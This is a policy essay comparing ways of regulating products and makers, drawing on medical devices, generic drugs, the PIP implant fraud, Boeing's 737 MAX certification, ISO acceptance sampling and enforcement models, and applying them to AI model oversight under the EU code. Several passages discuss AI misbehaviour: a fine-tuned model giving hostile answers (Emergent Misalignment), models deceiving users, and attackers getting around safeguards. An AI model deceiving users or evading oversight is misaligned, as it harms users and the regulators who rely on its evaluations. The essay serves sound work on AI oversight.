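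That figure probably overstates how much recall risk a device inherits from its predicate. Some kinds of device, such as infusion pumps, fail more often than others, and matching removes only part of that difference. Some of the predicates' recalls may also have come too late for a reviewer to act on. Even so, an association this strong suggests that a predicate's recall history helps predict recalls of the devices based on it, and the law allows the FDA to disregard much of that history. A device that its maker recalled voluntarily can still be a predicate, unless the FDA removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded.

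The FDA said in 2011 that it did not want to abolish the route, but it has gradually tightened it. Guidance from 2014 stopped makers from taking their intended use from one predicate and their technology from another. In 2018 the agency said almost a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and it wanted makers to choose newer ones. In draft guidance in September 2023, it urged makers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. Such guidance is advisory, and the statutory test is still equivalence to a single lawful predicate.

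For many devices this may be good enough. A slightly longer catheter does not need a clinical trial, and the low cost of the route lets makers improve their products gradually. But the ASR XL, which later failed, reached the market by this route, which Congress had meant such implants to use only temporarily. UCSF (2013) quoted Redberg as saying that full approval doesn't always involve randomised trials either.

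### Similar models in the EU code

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) allows a shorter review for "similarly safe or safer" models. It defines this category separately for each large-scale risk, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, so a new model can qualify for one risk but not another.

The developer compares the new model with a safe reference model. A model that reached the market before the code appeared in July 2025 can qualify without the full assessment that the code requires of later ones, which resembles how Congress treated devices already in use in 1976. Unlike the device law, the code also requires the developer to know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and to have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

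A developer can use another company's model as the reference model if the developer has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights. In practice, this favours companies that already have models, since they automatically count as knowing enough about their own.

| | Generic drug | 510(k) device | Similar AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | The original drug | Any lawful predicate | A safe reference model |
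| Main evidence | Same ingredient, matching blood levels | Same use, comparable technology | Same routes to harm, light benchmarks, no known risky difference |
| Numerical limit | 80–125 percent | None in general | None |
| Who decides before sale | The FDA | The FDA | The developer |

The exemption removes the requirements for independent testing before release and a published summary of the model's risk report. The developer also need not give outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, for any risk on which the model qualifies. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can skip the report update due every six months for its most capable models. If all its models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its safety framework.

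The exemption mostly removes scrutiny by people outside the company. The developer still has to identify the model's risks, run its own evaluations, protect the weights, report serious incidents and send a full report to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

The developer also decides whether the exemption applies and must justify the decision in its report. The AI Office does not approve models in advance, and it may receive the report only on the day the model goes on sale. It can accept the full report up to 15 business days late if it has received an interim version and considers the developer to be acting in good faith.

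In the generic drug scandal, companies deceived a regulator that at least examined each application before sale. Under the code, the company that benefits from the exemption is the first to judge whether it applies, and the exemption removes the outside testers most likely to notice a mistake.

Siméon Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, said in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that the provision is aimed at cases where a developer trains a large model and two smaller ones together, like Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it has little extra to do for them. This is a sensible use of the provision because the smaller models are both compared with one thoroughly tested model that is also the most capable of the three, much as every generic is compared with the original drug.

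### What could play the part of blood levels

Blood levels are useful because a swallowed drug has to pass through the blood to have most of its effects. The equivalent for an AI model would be something measurable that every route to a given harm has to pass through.

For deliberate misuse, capability is a fairly good measure of risk. A model that cannot plan the steps of a cyberattack cannot give an attacker much help with them. If the new model is weaker than the reference model at every skill the attack needs, and its safeguards are at least as strong, it should add no more risk. This argument depends on testing the right skills and on giving both models the same tools and reasoning time. Copies of the code differ on which skills to test. The Future of Life Institute's online edition requires benchmarks that cover both general abilities and those specific to the risk, but other copies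 require only "relevant" benchmarks.

For loss of control, a model's tendencies matter as much as its capabilities. Two models with identical scores in mathematics and coding may differ in how readily they deceive their users. A small change in training can also cause a large change in behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of insecure code. On a set of questions unrelated to coding, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original almost never did. A developer that compared the two versions only on general benchmarks could easily have judged them nearly equivalent.

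The code requires developers to look for known differences in such tendencies. But a difference is known only if somebody has looked for it properly, and the exemption reduces the number of people looking.

Even for capability, the comparison needs a rule for uncertain results. The code allows only a "negligible margin of error" in the benchmark scores and calls for developers to add a safety margin for measurement error, but it gives no figures. Suppose both models answer 50 of 100 benchmark questions correctly. If the answers are statistically independent, the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference in scores is about plus or minus 12 percentage points, so equal scores on a test this short don't rule out that the new model is more capable. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 3 points would take about 1,500 questions, or somewhat fewer if both models tend to miss the same ones.

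Bioequivalence rules handle noisy tests well because an applicant fails unless the whole confidence interval fits within the limits. An AI regulator could copy that rule even without a perfect counterpart to blood levels. It would set the largest acceptable increase for each dangerous skill before testing, and the developer would have to show that the true increase is smaller. If the test were too noisy to show this, the model would get a full assessment rather than a shorter review.

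### Small steps that add up

A comparison with the previous product can be accurate every time and still let risk grow. Suppose a developer releases one fully assessed model and then five successors, and the rules allow each successor to be 10 percent riskier than the model before it. The fifth successor's risk relative to the first model is

1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.61.

If each model is 10 percent riskier than its predecessor, the fifth successor is 61 percent riskier than the first model, which is the only one that anyone assessed in full. No comparison between a model and its predecessor would show an increase above 10 percent. With a release every two months, this would take ten months. The eighth successor would be more than twice as risky as the first model.

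The 10 percent figure is hypothetical, and the EU code does not permit any such figure. The code lets developers disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that cause no material increase in risk. But five increases that are each too small to matter can matter together, even if the developer is honest. If the tests cannot detect a 10 percent increase, even a careful developer will miss it each time. The errors are unlikely to cancel out, because developers choose changes that make models more capable.

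Comparing every successor with the same fully assessed model removes the problem. With a total allowance of 10 percent, the first successor in the example would just pass. The second, at 21 percent above the original, would need a full assessment. It could then serve as a new reference model based on its own evidence. The developer would pay for a full assessment at every second release instead of every sixth.

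US law already has a rule like this for medical devices. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, which is particularly useful for software that keeps learning. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. But if another device later claims equivalence to that device, the FDA compares it with the version it originally reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

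The EU code is less clear about whether a model that used the exemption can become the reference for the next one. A reference model must have completed the full assessment process. Samwald and colleagues describe models that use the exemption as having skipped or reduced parts of that process, which suggests that they do not qualify. However, the developer may have done everything the code required for such a model, and the code does not expressly forbid using it as a reference.

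The code is stricter than the device rules when a reference model loses its status, for instance because an incident shows that its risks were unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference for any model that relied on it or to complete the work it skipped. By contrast, a hip implant keeps its clearance when its predicate is recalled. But six months is a long time in AI, and by then the developer may have replaced the model that relied on the reference with a successor. The AI Office could prevent chains of models that each rely on the one before by stating that only a model with a full assessment of its own, including the outside tests, can serve as a reference.

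## Approving the company instead of the product

Reviewing each product by comparing it with an earlier one works badly when the maker changes the product every few weeks, because every version needs its own comparison. Some regulators have instead examined the maker's organisation and let that replace part of the review of each product. The FDA tried this with medical software, the European Union relied on it for breast implants, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers approve much of their companies' work on its behalf.

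### The FDA's precertification pilot

In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot programme for software that does a medical job by itself, such as an app that treats insomnia. The agency thought its usual review, designed for physical devices, suited such software poorly. According to the FDA's *Software Precertification Program* (2019), hardware makers change their products every few months or years, while software developers change theirs every few weeks or months. A reviewer may also learn too little from examining the code, because software often affects patients indirectly, through what they or their doctors do with its output. A developer that monitors its software in use can also fix faults much faster than an implant maker can.

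The FDA therefore proposed to assess the developer first. According to MacSurfer's *How Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and more are helping to modernize the FDA*, nine companies took part: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The agency stopped at nine because a federal paperwork law requires White House approval before an agency asks ten or more organisations the same questions.

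Each company volunteered for an "excellence appraisal". A team that included experts in software, medicine, product review, compliance and business operations spent three or four days with the company, looking for evidence of five qualities: product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture" of watching for problems and learning from them. The FDA divided these into twelve areas of practice, from leadership to the maintenance of released software. In each area, the company showed the team its methods and the figures it used to check that they worked, such as the number of critical defects or of old bugs that had returned.

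Companies had a lot of control over what the appraisers saw. They chose which business unit the appraisal covered and proposed their own performance figures. The FDA described the process as "interactive, collaborative, confidential" and contrasted it with a traditional audit. In one of the agency's worked examples, a company tracked how quickly it released changes and whether users' comments were favourable after a new feature came out. The company also tracked defects and complaints, but the stated purpose of the example was to get more people to use the software. A popular app could therefore have scored well without improving its users' health.

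The FDA planned two levels of precertification. Both required excellence in all five qualities, but Level 2 also required a proven track record of developing and maintaining products. The difference between the levels was therefore largely credit for reputation. The table shows what each level would have allowed. Minor changes would have needed no review at either level.

| Risk of the software | New product, Level 1 | New product, Level 2 | Major change, Level 1 | Major change, Level 2 |
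|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest (type IV) | Shorter review | Shorter review | Shorter review | Shorter review |
| Type III | Shorter review | Shorter review | Shorter review | No review |
| Type II | Shorter review | No review | No review | No review |
| Lowest (type I) | No review | No review | No review | No review |

A track record would have made a difference only for new products of type II and major changes to products of type III. The rest of the relief came from the appraisal and was also available to companies that had never sold a medical device. But the two differences were substantial. Type II includes software that gives doctors information about treatment options for a patient with a life-threatening condition, and a Level 2 company could have released such software without review.

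The shorter review would have dropped documents that mainly showed the company developed software in an orderly way, since the appraisal had already covered that. Reviewers would still have examined the clinical data, the medical algorithm, the product's specific hazards and its defences against hackers. The FDA also listed events that could lead to a new appraisal, including a merger, a major reorganisation, recurring harm to patients and a move into a new field of medicine.

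### Two reviews of the same software

The FDA planned to put the same products through both the new route and the traditional review, then compare the results to see whether the new route was as reliable. Only the traditional review would determine the FDA's decision on each product.

The agency started with software it had already reviewed. Staff wrote a mock appraisal summary, based on their visits to the nine companies and on public comments, and combined it with extracts from the original application. Experienced reviewers generally reported that they could have reached a decision from this smaller file. The FDA concluded in mid-2019 that the approach was feasible. But that September, Shuren (2019), the head of its device centre, told foreign regulators in *U.S. FDA Update* that the agency needed more appraisals before it could reach firm conclusions.

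MedTech Dive reported that Somryst, Pear's app for chronic insomnia, was the first new product to go through both reviews. The FDA received the application in June 2019 and cleared the app nearly nine months later, in March 2020, after an ordinary 510(k) review.

Later comparisons were less encouraging. The FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) reported that reviewers differed in which withheld documents they needed to reach a result comparable to a normal review. They did need the documents connecting a product's clinical evidence and performance to its intended use. Companies had plenty of figures on how people used their apps, but figures on whether patients got healthier were harder to find. The FDA also found that it could do much of an appraisal remotely.

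To get more test cases, the agency then planned to use products it had already authorised. Such a test can show whether the new route would wrongly delay good software. It provides little evidence of whether the route would let bad software through, as critics feared, because the old review was supposed to have removed such software from the sample.

The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 with its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). The agency had been able to test few devices, partly because only nine companies took part and partly because of a legal problem. It had limited the formal use of the new approach to "De Novo" applications, which are for novel devices with no equivalent already on the market. Approving one creates a new category of device, with rules that also bind any later product claiming equivalence to it. Rules written for a pilot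 participant would therefore have applied to competitors that had never joined. The FDA also could not make participants provide anything beyond what existing law required.

The report was also less positive about appraisal summaries than the 2019 update had been. Reviewers could work with a bare statement that a company was precertified, or with a detailed report that they could study alongside the product. Anything in between raised more questions than it answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen an appraisal. The early appraisals had no fixed criteria, so their results were too vague to support decisions about products. By the end, the FDA had collected 250 possible performance measures and found a company's results on such measures more informative than written procedures.

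The FDA found that an appraisal could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It could not identify even a group of low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. It still thought appraisals could shorten individual reviews by covering the development process once for all of a company's products, but that a full programme would need a new law.

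### Objections to precertification

Some people had already questioned the programme's legal authority. In October 2018 the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith asked the FDA what authority it had for the programme and how it would protect patients, and they wrote again a year later with further concerns. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer for device companies, had also warned the agency for years. Thompson thought the FDA had wasted time on a plan it should have known was unworkable, and he blamed the industry for cheering it on (Al-Faruque, 2022, *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*). MedTech Dive reported that he also doubted the agency could ever show the two routes to be equivalent.

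Al-Faruque also points out that established companies have more data to show an appraiser than start-ups do. Level 1 was meant to deal with this, but a new company would still have had to produce performance figures for processes it had hardly used. Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends*, warned that if reviewers need a detailed report on how the appraisal applies to each device, writing that report may be as much work as writing the documents it replaces.

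Pear's bankruptcy shows another weakness of approving the company. Pear filed in April 2023, and BioWorld reported that Nox Health, a sleep-medicine company, bought Somryst for $3.9 million. Somryst had been through a full review, so the evidence for it remained valid under the new owner. If the FDA had let Somryst onto the market because of Pear's good practices, much of the evidence for it would have disappeared with Pear.

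### The silicone in PIP's implants

The nine companies in the pilot had volunteered, and nobody suspected them of deceiving the appraisers. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows what can happen when a company deceives its appraisers.

In the EU, a certifier hired by the manufacturer, rather than a public authority, usually reviews a medical device before sale. These certifiers, called "notified bodies", are authorised by member states. Under the 1993 rules then in force, a notified body could approve a manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking its products. For the riskiest devices, it also examined a file describing the design.

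PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland in 1997. The file for PIP's breast implants specified an approved medical silicone, but for most of the 2000s the company filled most of them with its own cheaper gel, made from industrial silicone. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit beforehand. It never tested an implant or looked at the company's business records. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, later told police that his staff hid the evidence before the inspectors arrived.

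Surgeons eventually noticed that PIP's implants ruptured unusually often, and in March 2010 French government inspectors found the unapproved gel at the factory. By then about 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants. In 2013 a French court sentenced Mas to four years in prison.

PIP was insolvent, so many patients sued the certifier, TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000. According to Brick Court Chambers' summary of the case, she argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone. The German Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) what the device rules had required TÜV to do.

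In February 2017 the CJEU ruled that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But once there was evidence that a device might not comply, the certifier had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. Henderson Chambers' *Product Liability Alerter on Schmitt v TUV Rheinland* (2017) describes this as a "duty to be alert". National law determined whether a careless certifier owed patients compensation, and national courts reached different answers. In June 2017 the German court rejected Schmitt's claim, while in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found that TÜV had been negligent.

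The ruling may well have been a correct reading of the 1993 rules, but it shows how little those rules required of a certifier. A certifier had to act on signs of fraud but did not have to look for them, and a company that knew when inspectors were coming could hide those signs.

### Looking at the product again

The European Commission had already recommended in 2013 that certifiers make unannounced visits at least once every three years, but the recommendation had no legal force. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation, which has applied since May 2021, made such visits compulsory, but only once every five years. During the visit, the certifier must normally test a sample of finished devices, or of items from the production line, to check that they match the approved design. It can also take samples from the market.

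Even a tiny sample would probably have exposed PIP. If three-quarters of a factory's implants contain the wrong gel, two implants picked at random will both contain the right gel only one time in sixteen. Sampling is much worse at finding rare faults, for the same reason that a short run of clean model releases cannot rule out a low defect rate. Product tests therefore work best against the profitable kind of deception, in which a company cuts costs on nearly every item.

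For the riskiest devices, the certifier must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the amounts a company made or bought match the number of devices it produced. The second check is close to what Schmitt thought TÜV should have done with the invoices. A company that sells 100,000 implants but has bought only enough approved silicone for 25,000 has to explain the difference, however good its written procedures are.

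These changes kept the examination of the manufacturer's quality system and added checks that the factory followed its procedures. But a fraud that began just after one unannounced visit could still run for almost five years before the next.

### Who signed for the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have delegated work to the industry for much longer, and in a different way. The FAA sets detailed safety requirements for every aircraft. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, the person who confirms that each design meets them is often an employee of the manufacturer acting on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees when it developed the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that supervised them had a little over 40 staff.

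An airliner needs two kinds of approval. A type certificate confirms that the design is safe, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that a particular aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA itself issued the 737 MAX's type certificate in March 2017, as an amendment to the one first issued for the 737 in 1967, but it had delegated most of the checking to Boeing. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to the company, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

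Delegation had also changed. Individual engineers at Boeing had once answered directly to the FAA for their approvals, but under the newer system they answered to Boeing managers, who also had to meet a schedule.

### How the FAA lost track of the software

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose back down. In the original design, MCAS worked only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Two different kinds of sensor had to agree before it acted.

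In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The software could now move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before, and could do so repeatedly based on readings from one sensor, which measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air. That same month, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials responsible for pilot training agreed, believing that the software still operated only in rare situations.

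Some FAA staff knew about the change, including some involved in flight tests. But different groups held different parts of the information, and the safety assessment the FAA had received still described the weaker version. According to the inspector general, the agency did not analyze MCAS in detail itself until January 2019. A Lion Air MAX had already crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, after a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in a similar way in March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

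After an 18-month investigation, the Democratic staff of the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise and correct an MCAS failure within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and had called the result "catastrophic". Several of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this session, but the investigators found no sign that any of them had told the agency.

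The investigators also found minutes of a 2013 meeting where Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives within Boeing agreed with this approach. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded reported feeling undue pressure. The investigators also blamed FAA managers, who had overruled their own engineers on other safety questions after Boeing objected.

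In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department worth over $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted the only one who stood trial. More troubling, House investigators found that the MAX had met the FAA's requirements. Delegation had kept information from the FAA, but the requirements had also allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would react quickly.

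### Reform, and the return of Boeing's powers

Congress kept delegation when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, but changed who controls the people who do the delegated work. The FAA must now approve each of them individually and assign them an FAA adviser. Managers who interfere with their work face penalties. A manufacturer must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's input. The FAA must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates approval of a new and critical feature.

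It is hard to tell how well this has worked. A panel of experts set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation had made interference less likely, but that managers could still retaliate against employees who raised concerns. The FAA renewed Boeing's overall authority in 2022 and 2025, each time for three years instead of the usual five.

The FAA had separately taken back the final checks on newly built aircraft. It began issuing all airworthiness certificates itself for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, the latter because of production faults. In September 2025, Boeing and the FAA began issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could again certify all its new MAX and 787 aircraft, because its findings and Boeing's had been similar (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).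 The change took effect on 20 July (Corry, 2026, *US FAA to allow Boeing self certify ALL of its B737 MAX*).

Those ten months were a better trial than the FDA's pilot. Boeing was building about 40 MAXs a month, so each side probably checked around 200 aircraft, and the FAA could compare the results before it gave up its own checks. But Boeing's inspectors knew that the FAA was comparing their findings with its own, and they may be less strict once it stops. The trial also tested only whether finished aircraft matched their design, and the crashes came from a design fault.

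### The case for delegation

The strongest practical argument for delegation is that an aircraft's designers usually understand it best. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. Even with that money, it would have had to hire many of its experts from the manufacturers, and their knowledge of new designs would soon have been out of date.

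Flying also became very safe under this system. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no US passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person. This wasn't all due to delegation, since pilot training, maintenance, accident investigation and near-miss reporting also improved. But such a record would have been unlikely if the system had routinely approved dangerous designs. An official committee that reviewed the MAX's certification for the transport secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound and that the FAA should improve it.

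Taking powers back did not always help, either. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers at the factory had not put four bolts back. The FAA was then issuing all the MAX's airworthiness certificates, so a government inspector had approved the aircraft, but the place where the bolts belonged was out of sight by the final check. Funk quotes the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, as saying that returning the final checks to Boeing would let inspectors concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

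These are good arguments for using a maker's experts to assess its products, but much weaker ones for skipping the assessment, as the FDA had planned to do for some software. Aviation's record comes from a system in which someone, even if employed by Boeing, had to show that every new design met detailed requirements.

### What each examination could see

| | FDA precertification | PIP's certification | Boeing's delegated certification |
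|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | An FDA team | A certifier hired by the maker | Boeing employees acting for the FAA, under its supervision |
| What the examiner could see | Working practices, defect counts, responses to complaints | Written procedures, the design file and a factory that expected visitors | Designs, test results and simulator sessions |
| What remained hidden | From the FDA: whether a particular app worked and was secure | From TÜV: the gel in the implants | From many FAA officials: how powerful MCAS had become |

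The remedies differ because the assessors lacked information for different reasons. The FDA's appraisers could have spent another week at each company without learning whether its next app worked, because the app might not exist yet. TÜV could have found the gel by testing an implant or arriving unannounced. Testing a finished MAX with a simulated sensor fault would also have helped, but Boeing already had most of the necessary information, and the FAA mainly needed the people who knew about it to speak up.

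AI developers resemble all three in some ways. They change their products as often as the companies in the FDA's pilot and, like Boeing, know more about those products than any regulator does. The FDA's experience supports reusing evidence about a developer's procedures across several models while still testing each model's abilities and security separately.

A regulator could also adapt the checks that would have caught PIP. A verifier could arrive unannounced and compare the digital fingerprint of the model serving customers with that of the version the developer tested. It could also compare the computing power a developer has used with the training runs it has declared, much as a certifier can now compare silicone purchases with finished implants. The developer would have to explain a large gap, though the gap would not prove that it had hidden a model, since failed experiments also use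 computing power.

MCAS would have been harder to catch in this way, because the version Boeing put into service was the one it had tested. The danger came from a change the company understood better than the officials who relied on its earlier description. An AI developer could create the same problem by giving a model new tools after outside reviewers had finished assessing it. To prevent this, a regulator could require the developer to report such changes to everyone who had relied on the old description, and protect employees who report them when their managers do not.

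## Setting the depth of inspection by past results

A regulator can also keep checking every company but use past results to decide how often and how thoroughly. A company with a clean record gets lighter inspection, but returns to full inspection after a bad result. Buyers of factory goods have done this for decades, and environmental and drug regulators do something similar when they choose which plants to visit.

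### Batches that earn lighter sampling

A buyer who receives a batch of 10,000 screws cannot test them all, so an inspector draws a random sample, counts the faulty screws, and uses the count to accept or reject the whole batch. The best-known rules for this come from the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 2859 family of standards. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, traces them to an American military standard, MIL-STD 105.

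Inspection starts at a "normal" level, and the results then move it up or down.

| From | To | When |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Tightened | Two batches out of five or fewer in a row fail |
| Tightened | Normal | Five batches in a row pass |
| Tightened | Sampling stops | Five batches fail during tightened inspection |
| Normal | Reduced | The producer's score reaches 30, production is steady and the responsible authority agrees |
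| Reduced | Normal | One batch fails, or production becomes irregular |
| Normal or reduced | Skip-lot (new in 2026) | The last ten batches meet set criteria, and the producer and product both qualify |

All rows but the last describe the 1999 edition, as set out in FAO's *Information Document on Practical Examples of Sampling Plans*, written for food inspectors, and SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. Instron's *Acceptance Sampling*, a software manual, explains the score. If the sampling plan allows at most one faulty item, each accepted batch adds two points, so a producer needs fifteen accepted batches in a row to reach the required score. If the plan allows more, a batch adds three points only if it would also have passed a stricter limit, and ten such batches in a row are enough. Any batch that doesn't earn points resets the score to zero.

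Reduced inspection uses a smaller sample, so it misses more problems. Suppose 5 percent of the items in a batch are faulty and one faulty item in the sample is enough to reject the batch. A sample of 50 misses the problem 8 percent of the time, and a sample of 20 misses it 36 percent of the time.

The third edition of ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) added a skip-lot level, at which some batches are not inspected. Under the final draft (ISO, 2025), the inspector checks two batches in five, chosen at random. To qualify, a producer needs both a run of good batches and a satisfactory quality assurance system, so the rule combines a track record with an assessment of present procedures.

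Another ISO standard, *Acceptance sampling procedures by attributes* (2017), bases the sample size on a producer's "credit". *Credit in Acceptance Sampling on Attributes* (Klaassen, 2000) defined credit as the number of items accepted since the last rejection. The more credit a producer has, the smaller the sample. Under the ISO standard, a single faulty item in a sample resets the credit to zero, and if the next batch fails too, the inspector checks every item in it. The user can also cap the credit, which limits how far a long run of good batches can shrink the sample.

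### Ten releases are not ten batches

These rules assume that the factory keeps making the same thing in the same way. ISO intends its main standard for a continuing series of batches from one producer using one production process, and a producer with two processes must qualify for lighter inspection separately for each. The credit standard goes further and requires items that are "intended to be identical".

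A factory might produce ten batches in a morning, but a developer that releases four AI models a year takes two and a half years to release ten, and by then it is making a different product. For example, no models trained to reason before answering had been released by June 2024, but they were ordinary by December 2026, two and a half years later.

The credit standard also includes a warning that a short series can turn out worse than the guaranteed limit, because the guarantee covers the average quality of everything the buyer accepts over the long run. The warning would apply to a developer with ten model releases, which is a very short series.

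Skip-lot sampling would be even worse. If an inspector checks two batches in five at random, the first bad batch has a 60 percent chance of going unchecked. If it does, the next check comes two and a half batches later on average. That is a fraction of a morning in a factory but more than seven months for a developer with four releases a year, and the defective model would be in use all that time.

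The rules fit better once a model is in service, because a developer may run one unchanged version for months. An outside reviewer could check a random sample of its sessions each day, starting with 1,000 and dropping to 300 after a long clean run. The reviewer would return to 1,000 after one serious failure, or if the developer changed the weights, added a tool or weakened a safeguard. Even then, the process is only partly stable, because attackers keep learning how to get around an unchanged model's safeguards.

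### Harrington's two groups

The law often limits how much pollution regulators can fine a violator, a problem factory inspectors don't have. *Regulatory dealing*, a later paper on the subject, notes that firms complied a good part of the time even though the US Environmental Protection Agency seldom pursued the violations it saw and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of complying.

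Winston Harrington offered an explanation in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988). In his model, the regulator divides firms into a trusted group, which it rarely inspects, and a target group, which it inspects often. A trusted firm caught breaking the rules moves to the target group and can return only after an inspection finds it complying. Harrington also let the fines differ between the groups, but an example with equal fines shows how the model works.

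Suppose 100 factories would each have to spend $60,000 a year to comply with the rules, and the largest fine the law allows is $100,000. The regulator can carry out 30 inspections a year. If it spreads them evenly, a violator's expected fine is $30,000, so every factory breaks the rules because complying costs more.

Now suppose the regulator inspects trusted factories with a probability of 10 percent a year and target factories with a probability of 50 percent. A target factory that passes an inspection has a one-in-five chance of returning to the trusted group, so a complying factory has a 10 percent chance of getting out each year. If factories value next year's costs at 95 percent of this year's, the calculation for a target factory is as follows:

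- Breaking the rules costs $50,000 a year in expected fines, which is $10,000 less than complying.
- Being in the target group costs about $208,000 more, over the long run, than being in the trusted group.
- Complying gives a 10 percent chance of saving that amount from next year, and that chance is worth about $20,000 today.

So the factory complies, even though the fine alone would not be enough to make it do so. Each year a tenth of the trusted factories move to the target group and a tenth of the target factories move back, so the groups settle at 50 each. The regulator still makes 30 inspections (5 of trusted factories and 25 of target factories), but half the factories now comply at any given time, whereas none did before.

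### Where the leverage runs out

The factories in this example follow the rules to get out of the target group, then break them while the regulator trusts them, until an inspector catches them. For ordinary pollution, having half the factories comply is much better than having none comply. For AI models that could cause a catastrophe, it would be a bad result, because a developer with the same incentives would cut corners on the models that its good record had protected from inspection.

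Splitting factories into two groups can also produce less compliance than inspecting them all equally often. If complying cost $20,000 a year, equal inspection would make every factory comply all the time, since the expected fine is $30,000. In the trusted group the expected fine is only $10,000, so factories would break the rules while they were in it. Harrington's scheme is useful when fines are too low for equal inspection to secure full compliance.

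This approach also needs firms that care about the future. A factory that valued next year's costs at half of this year's would stay in the target group and pay the fines, and a developer in a close race to release its next model may think similarly. Inspections also have to find violations. Heyes (1994) pointed out that inspectors can miss a violation or fail to gather enough evidence for a penalty, and that a firm's technology affects the odds.

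In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) had laboratory participants move between two groups like those in Harrington's model. Compliance changed less sharply than the model predicted, and a simple model of people making imperfect decisions explained the difference. A regulator who set inspection rates at the exact point where Harrington's model predicts compliance will begin would probably get less compliance than expected.

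More inspections may also be a weak threat on their own. In data on water pollution, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, including its effect on how other plants saw the regulator. An additional inspection did much less, and they detected no effect from non-monetary penalties. *Regulatory dealing* questions Harrington's explanation altogether, proposing instead that the agency may overlook some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

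Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found a version of the scheme that needs fewer inspections. The regulator moves firms into the target group at random, without waiting to catch them, and releases them only after they pass an inspection. In the example, the regulator could stop inspecting the trusted factories and move a tenth of them into the target group each year. Half the factories would still comply, with 25 inspections instead of 30. A firm's record then affects only when it leaves the target group.

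All these schemes assume far more firms than the regulator can inspect. Only a dozen or so developers have published safety frameworks, so a reasonably funded regulator could examine every major release and use past results to decide which developers should get extra visits.

### Which factories the FDA visits

US law long required the FDA to inspect American drug factories every two years but set no interval for foreign ones. In 2012 Congress replaced this with a risk-based schedule. The agency must now consider a factory's compliance history and recalls, the dangers of the drugs it makes, and whether an inspector has been there in the past four years. Congress made a similar change for device factories in 2017. A clean history lowers a factory's priority for inspection, but that priority rises again as time passes without a visit.

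The record can also affect approvals. The FDA may approve a drug without first inspecting the factory if the factory has recently passed an inspection for similar work.

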